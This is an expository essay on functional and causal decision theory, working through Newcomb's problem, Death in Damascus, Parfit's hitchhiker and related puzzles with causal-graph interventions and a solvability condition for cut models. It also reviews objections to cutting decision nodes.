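In Newcomb's problem, D has arrows to both the act A and the prediction P, and both of these have arrows to V. With 1 for one box, 0 for both boxes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the equations are:

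- A = D
- P = D with probability 0.99, and P = 1 − D otherwise
- V = 1,000,000·P + 1,000·(1 − A)

The expected payoff is 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars under do(D = 1) and 0.01 · 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars under do(D = 0), so the agent takes one box. Cutting A instead of D leaves P unchanged, so taking both boxes then pays 1,000 dollars more than taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arrow from D to P by comparing the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both calculators show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not compute the agent's decision, so the graph for that problem has no arrow from D to the cancer. An agent that enjoys smoking therefore smokes.

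### When every action leaves one solution

This graph has no loop, but D becomes part of one if the agent sees the prediction before choosing. The rule then works only if the equations left after each cut have a solution, and normally only one. Otherwise, E[V | do(D = a)] may have no definite value. Bongers and colleagues do not discuss decision nodes, but their theorem on solving part of a model gives the condition.

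After do(D = a), the remaining equations are those of the other variables, with a substituted for D. So if the agent has finitely many actions, these equations have exactly one solution for every action a if and only if the model is uniquely solvable with respect to all variables except D. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient here because the agent has to compare all its actions.

The restriction to finitely many actions matters. Suppose D can be any real number, e is drawn from a normal distribution, and X = 0 if D ≠ e but X = X + 1 if D = e. Any action chosen before e is drawn leaves exactly one solution with probability 1, but for every e the action D = e leaves none, so the condition fails.

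The condition does not involve the equation for D, so loops that pass through D cannot make it fail. If every loop passes through D, the other equations are acyclic and the condition holds. A loop that does not pass through D remains when D is cut, and the condition then depends on whether that loop's equations have exactly one solution.

The result depends on which node the agent cuts. Suppose the agent sees the prediction P, and the predictor made it by running the agent's program. Then D = f(P), P = D and A = D. Cutting D gives P = A = a. Cutting A leaves the loop between D and P in place, with no solution if the program defies the prediction and two if it copies it. Causal decision theory, which cuts A, therefore cannot assign a value to either act of the defiant agent. For the copying agent, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one in each solution, but the equations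 do not determine which solution holds.

### Four cases

The cases in the table apply the condition and do not come from the papers.

| Agent | Equations | Before the cut | do(D = 1) | do(D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | D = 1 − P, P = D | no solution | P = 1 | P = 0 |
| Copying | D = P, P = D | P = 0 or P = 1 | P = 1 | P = 0 |
| Follows program X | D = X, X = Y, Y = X XOR D | X = Y = D = 0 | no solution | X = Y = 0 or X = Y = 1 |
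| Always one box, two predictors | D = 1, P = D·Q, Q = D·P | P = Q = 0 or P = Q = 1 | P = Q = 0 or P = Q = 1 | P = Q = 0 |

For the defiant agent, the cut deletes the equation that caused the problem. With transparent boxes, do(D = 1) is worth 1,000,000 dollars and do(D = 0) is worth 1,000. These are the payoffs of programs that return the same answer whatever they see, so we cannot infer from them what the defiant program would earn. An agent that acts on this comparison takes one box and is therefore no longer defiant.

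Soares and Levinstein discuss a problem in which an agent wants to defy a prediction. Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. Survival is worth 1,000 dollars to the agent, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs 1 dollar. A causal decision theorist who adjusts its beliefs until neither city looks better expects to stay with probability 0.5005. It then values each city at 499.50 dollars, although it knows that it will die in either. Cutting D changes Death's location along with the agent's, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing −1, and the agent stays.

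In a variation, fleeing is free and a merchant sells a truly random coin for 1 dollar. Death can predict whether the agent buys the coin but not how it lands. After the cut, buying the coin and following it is worth 0.5 · 1,000 − 1 = 499 dollars, while choosing either city directly is worth 0, so an agent using functional decision theory buys the coin. An agent using causal decision theory doesn't, because at any stage of its deliberation at least one city seems to be worth 500 dollars or more.

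For the copying agent, the loop has two solutions, and each cut produces one of them. The agent compares the two and picks the better one, so the cut works as a rule for selecting a solution by the agent's own payoff. None of the selection rules for the switch example used the payoffs in this way. This rule is available only if the choice between the solutions is the agent's to make.

In the third case, the agent returns whatever program X returns, X copies program Y, and Y copies X if the agent returns 0 but returns the opposite of X if the agent returns 1. Before the cut, the only solution has every value at 0. If we cut the decision node and set it to 1, X still copies Y but Y returns the opposite of X, so the equations have no solution. If we set it to 0, the value the agent actually returns, X and Y copy each other, so they can both return 0 or both return 1. The agent's original equation,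 D = X, ruled out the second solution, because X = 1 would make D = 1 and hence Y = 0, which contradicts X = Y. The linear feedback system described earlier behaves similarly if x3 is the decision, because it has one solution before x3 is fixed and almost surely none afterward.

In the last case, the opaque box holds the million only if both predictors approve. Each approves only if it expects the agent to take one box and the other predictor to approve. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars. Taking one box is worth either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing, and the agent's choice cannot determine which, because the loop between the predictors does not pass through D. If the predictors are programs that run each other, neither halts. If each has a small chance of looking only at the agent, both approve with probability 1 under do(D = 1), just as two grounded FairBots cooperate.

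A loop that survives the cut can be harmless. Suppose two forecasters publish forecasts P and Q, each the average of the agent's true choice D and the other's forecast, so that P = 0.5·D + 0.5·Q and Q = 0.5·D + 0.5·P. For each value of D, the only solution is P = Q = D.

### Replacing calls instead of running them

Two programs that run each other never halt, so an agent cannot evaluate its options by running a predictor that runs the agent. The cut avoids this. As a program, the rule looks like this:

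```
fdt(model):
    for each action a:
        in model, replace every call to fdt(model) with a
        value[a] = expected payoff of the result
    return the action with the highest value
```

When the predictor's code calls the agent, the call returns *a* immediately. The evaluation halts if the rest of the model does, and it needs one pass for each action. If two predictors in the model run each other, the pass still never ends. This is the computational equivalent of a loop that bypasses *D*.

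Simulation means running the program to find out what it returns, and the run may not finish. Substitution means replacing the program's output with a, without checking whether the program would return a. For every action except the one finally chosen, it would not.

The replacement requires the agent to find all the calls to its own procedure. This is easy if the predictor runs the agent's exact text. But the predictor might run a faithful translation into another programming language, which still looks for the original text when it searches its model. The agent then finds nothing to replace, so it runs the predictor, which runs the translation, which runs the predictor again, and so on without end. An agent can recognise copies in many particular cases, but by Rice's theorem no program can decide in general whether another program computes the same function as it does.

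The model must also contain a node for the output of a procedure that runs on that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference harmless. Kleene's recursion theorem shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent needs only the node's name to build the model. If it needed the node's value, it would have to finish deciding before it could start.

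### Supposing an impossible output

If a deterministic procedure returns 1 on a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity, and can no more return 0 than 6288 + 1048 can equal 3159. The equations can still have exactly one solution after the cut. For example, if S is the sum and two calculators display X = S and Y = S, then do(S = 3159) gives X = Y = 3159. This solution is consistent only because the cut deleted the part of the model that describes addition.

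Deleting an equation is safer than adding a false statement to a set of true ones, because one can prove anything from a contradiction. DIMCID, the proof-searching program described earlier, had this problem when it proved that it would not cooperate.

However, deletion does not determine what else changes. Let T be 6288 + 1047, which is 7335, and suppose S is set to 3159. T becomes 3158 if the arrow runs from S to T, but stays at 7335 if it runs from T to S. Both models have one solution for every value of S, so the solvability condition does not determine which model is right. Arithmetic does not either, because it only requires S = T + 1.

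Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's beliefs to suppose that a logical sentence holds. They do not know how to define it, so their theory takes the graph as an input instead. They think the theory's largest open problem may be how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment. They see the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians already reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be contradictory. But a mathematician who does not know whether a conjecture is true is in a different position from an agent that supposes something it could prove false.

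They also consider whether the agent could ask which other procedure it should have used, since it is possible to run a different program. This does not help, because the predictor has examined the agent's actual procedure. The agent would have to imagine a predictor that treats this procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

A predictor may also run only an approximation of the agent. Soares and Levinstein want the two outputs to vary together even then, but acknowledge that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms or of impossible suppositions. They hold that it is clear what depends on what in the problems they discuss, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath consists in how one's procedure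 responds to such situations, the graph has an arrow from D to psychopathy, and the agent refrains. They mention another model, in which psychopathy partly controls the act. Cutting D then leaves the probability of being a psychopath unchanged, and pressing is best if that probability is low enough.

### Cutting a rule or a state of mind

Two other proposals move the cut to a different node. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable that sets how it responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule R, the response function f of earlier examples. On their account, functional decision theory chooses the rule r that maximises E[U | do(R = r)], where U is the payoff, without conditioning on what the agent has observed.

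This changes which loops the cut breaks. Suppose the decision D responds, by a rule R, to an accurate prediction P of itself. Then D = R(P) and P = D, and because this loop does not pass through R, choosing R does not break it. The defiant rule, which does the opposite of what is predicted, leaves no solution, and the copying rule, which does what is predicted, leaves two. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require predictions to depend on the rule and not on the decision, which makes the graph acyclic and gives every rule an outcome. The usual repair of the transparent-box problem, predicting what the agent would do on seeing a full box, is a special case.

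Their graphs also separate two features of the theory. One is the choice of a rule without conditioning on observations, which they call updatelessness. The other is a logical notion of causation, under which intervening on the agent's source code changes every copy of it. They describe six theories, four of which rely on cuts:

| Theory | What it cuts | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a twin |
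|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | the decision, in a physical graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless causal | the rule, in a physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateful functional | the decision, in a logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Functional | the rule, in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the twin's dilemma, two players with the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma. In a physical graph, their similarity comes from a common cause, and cutting the agent's rule disconnects it from that cause. The logical graph instead has an arrow from the agent's rule, R, to the twin's, R′. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could draw arrows in both directions, which would give the two copiers' equations, R = R′ and R′ = R. When the agent cuts its own node, only R′ = R remains, which corresponds to the one-way arrow they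 draw.

They conclude that functional decision theory has an epistemic problem. Experimenters can randomly assign acts or rules to people who face a decision and record what happens, but no one can yet say how to find the effects of intervening on a mathematical function, even in principle. They suggest conditioning on the rule, which needs only observational data, instead of cutting it. The two approaches seem to give different recommendations only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

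Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, keeps to ordinary physical causation. Ordinary decision graphs contain acts and events but not the deliberation that leads to the act. Spohn's reflexive decision graphs add a node for the agent's decision situation, the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. In Newcomb's problem this node causes both the act and the prediction, so an agent that evaluates its options at this node takes one box. Without the node, an arrow seems to run backwards from the act to the prediction, which Spohn explains as a result of omitting the common cause.

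The proposal fits Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle better. A scientist will pay an agent 10,000 dollars tomorrow if a brain scanner finds by midnight tonight that the agent intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make the agent ill for a few hours. Once the scan is over, the agent has no reason to drink. But if the agent really decides before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and deciding to drink is worth the illness.

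Newcomb's agent usually starts deliberating only after the prediction. Spohn replies that the agent may discover while deliberating that it was committed to one box all along, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. Spohn allows that this may be the weak part of the account. On this account, the cut concerns a state of mind that exists before the choice. An advantage is that this state could have been different, so supposing it different is not supposing a mathematical impossibility. Unlike the logical cut, Spohn's cut does not affect a twin on the other side of the universe who runs the same program for unrelated reasons.

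### Observations that depend on the decision

An agent may already have observed something downstream of the node it cuts. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and takes the traveller to town only after predicting payment on arrival. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to define the logical version of do, gives the rescue a value of 1,000 and the payment a cost of 1.

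Let D = 1 mean that the traveller's procedure pays, and let T = 1 mean that the traveller is in town. If the driver never errs, T = D. If a traveller already in town then holds T = 1 fixed, do(D = 0) has no solution, because the observation adds the equation T = 1 while T = D requires T = 0. If the driver sometimes errs, there is a solution in which the prediction was wrong. Not paying is then worth 1,000 and paying is worth 999, so the traveller does not pay, and an accurate driver leaves such travellers in the desert.

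The post therefore defines the operation in three steps: forget the values of all nodes downstream of D, cut the arrows into D, and condition on D = a. Paying is then worth 999, and not paying is worth 0. The forgetting step makes no difference for physical causation, because nobody has observed the effects of an act they are still choosing.

The post also considers forgetting downstream values without cutting the incoming arrows. An agent using this version also pays the driver, but it is vulnerable to a kind of blackmail. Suppose the agent has proved that it will either die soon or burn ten dollars, but not both. Burning the money is then evidence of survival but does not cause it, and the agent burns the money. The post leaves open which version is preferable.

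To build the graph, the post suggests starting from an intuitive guess and checking whether the agent's beliefs about the logical facts show the conditional independences that the graph implies. This check can reject a bad guess, but the method still needs a guess to start from. Facts that the agent already knows have probabilities near 0 or 1 and reveal nothing, so the agent would have to go back to a state in which it did not yet know them. Alternatively, it could treat two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure. A reader objected that this proof-based test can represent only positive dependence, since a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

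Yudkowsky and Soares handle observations by giving the procedure a separate node for each one. With transparent boxes, one node stands for its output on seeing the million and another for its output on seeing an empty box, and the prediction depends only on the first. An agent that sees the million cuts the first node but does not update its probabilities on what it sees. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the expected value of taking one box is 990,010 dollars and that of taking both is 11,000. So the agent takes only the one box and gives up the extra 1,000 dollars, even though it can see the million.

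### Objections to the cut

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which computations are the agent's own. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on how we interpret the sign. A good reply to this example is that an agent that knows the relabelling can use one calculator to predict the other, whether or not we say they run the same algorithm, and a predictor's model of the agent needs only this kind of correspondence. The reply does not cover approximate copies, for which no single relabelling is right every time.

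MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory must switch suddenly from taking both boxes to taking one as predictors gradually become more sophisticated, because a predictor that guesses from nationality does not run the agent's algorithm and a perfect simulator does. Uncertainty about the graph makes this less strange. Suppose the prediction follows D with probability h and is otherwise independent of it. Taking one box raises the chance of the million by h and costs 1,000 dollars, so it is better when h is above 0.001. At h = 0.001 the two options have the same expected value, so the agent loses nothing by switching. If the predictor otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin, it is then right 50.05 per cent of the time, which is also where one-boxers start to do better on average. The agent still needs a way to estimate h, which requires the missing theory of similarity.

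Another objection is that some problems penalize agents for using the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. After the cut, the copy always matches the functional decision theorist, who is therefore punished whatever it does, while other agents can avoid punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as unfair and would compare it with one that punishes a causal decision theorist for matching its own copy. They concede that they have no general method for constructing such counterparts, so their claim that the theory does best in all fair problems is not yet precise.

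The hardest cases for the theory are those in which the agent sees that its policy has already failed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has started a program that will cause the agent 1,000,000 dollars of damage unless the agent pays 1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly starts it against 0.09 per cent of those who refuse, refusing costs 900 dollars on average. Paying costs 1,000, since the blackmailer always targets those who pay, so the agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

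In MacAskill's starker example, an agent must take one of two boxes, and the right one costs 100 dollars. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor has left a note saying that it did predict this. Under do(D = left), the bomb is almost certainly absent, and the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. The theory therefore recommends the left box, even though the agent knows from the note that the bomb is there and will kill it.

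A defender can reply that almost no one who follows this policy ever sees such a note, and nearly all of them save 100 dollars. That is a good reason to want the policy before the prediction is made. But an agent who has the note knows it is not in one of the cases where the policy saves money. If it cuts its physical act and keeps the observation, taking the left box kills it and taking the right box costs it 100 dollars. Both ways of cutting leave exactly one solution for each box, so solvability gives no reason to prefer either.
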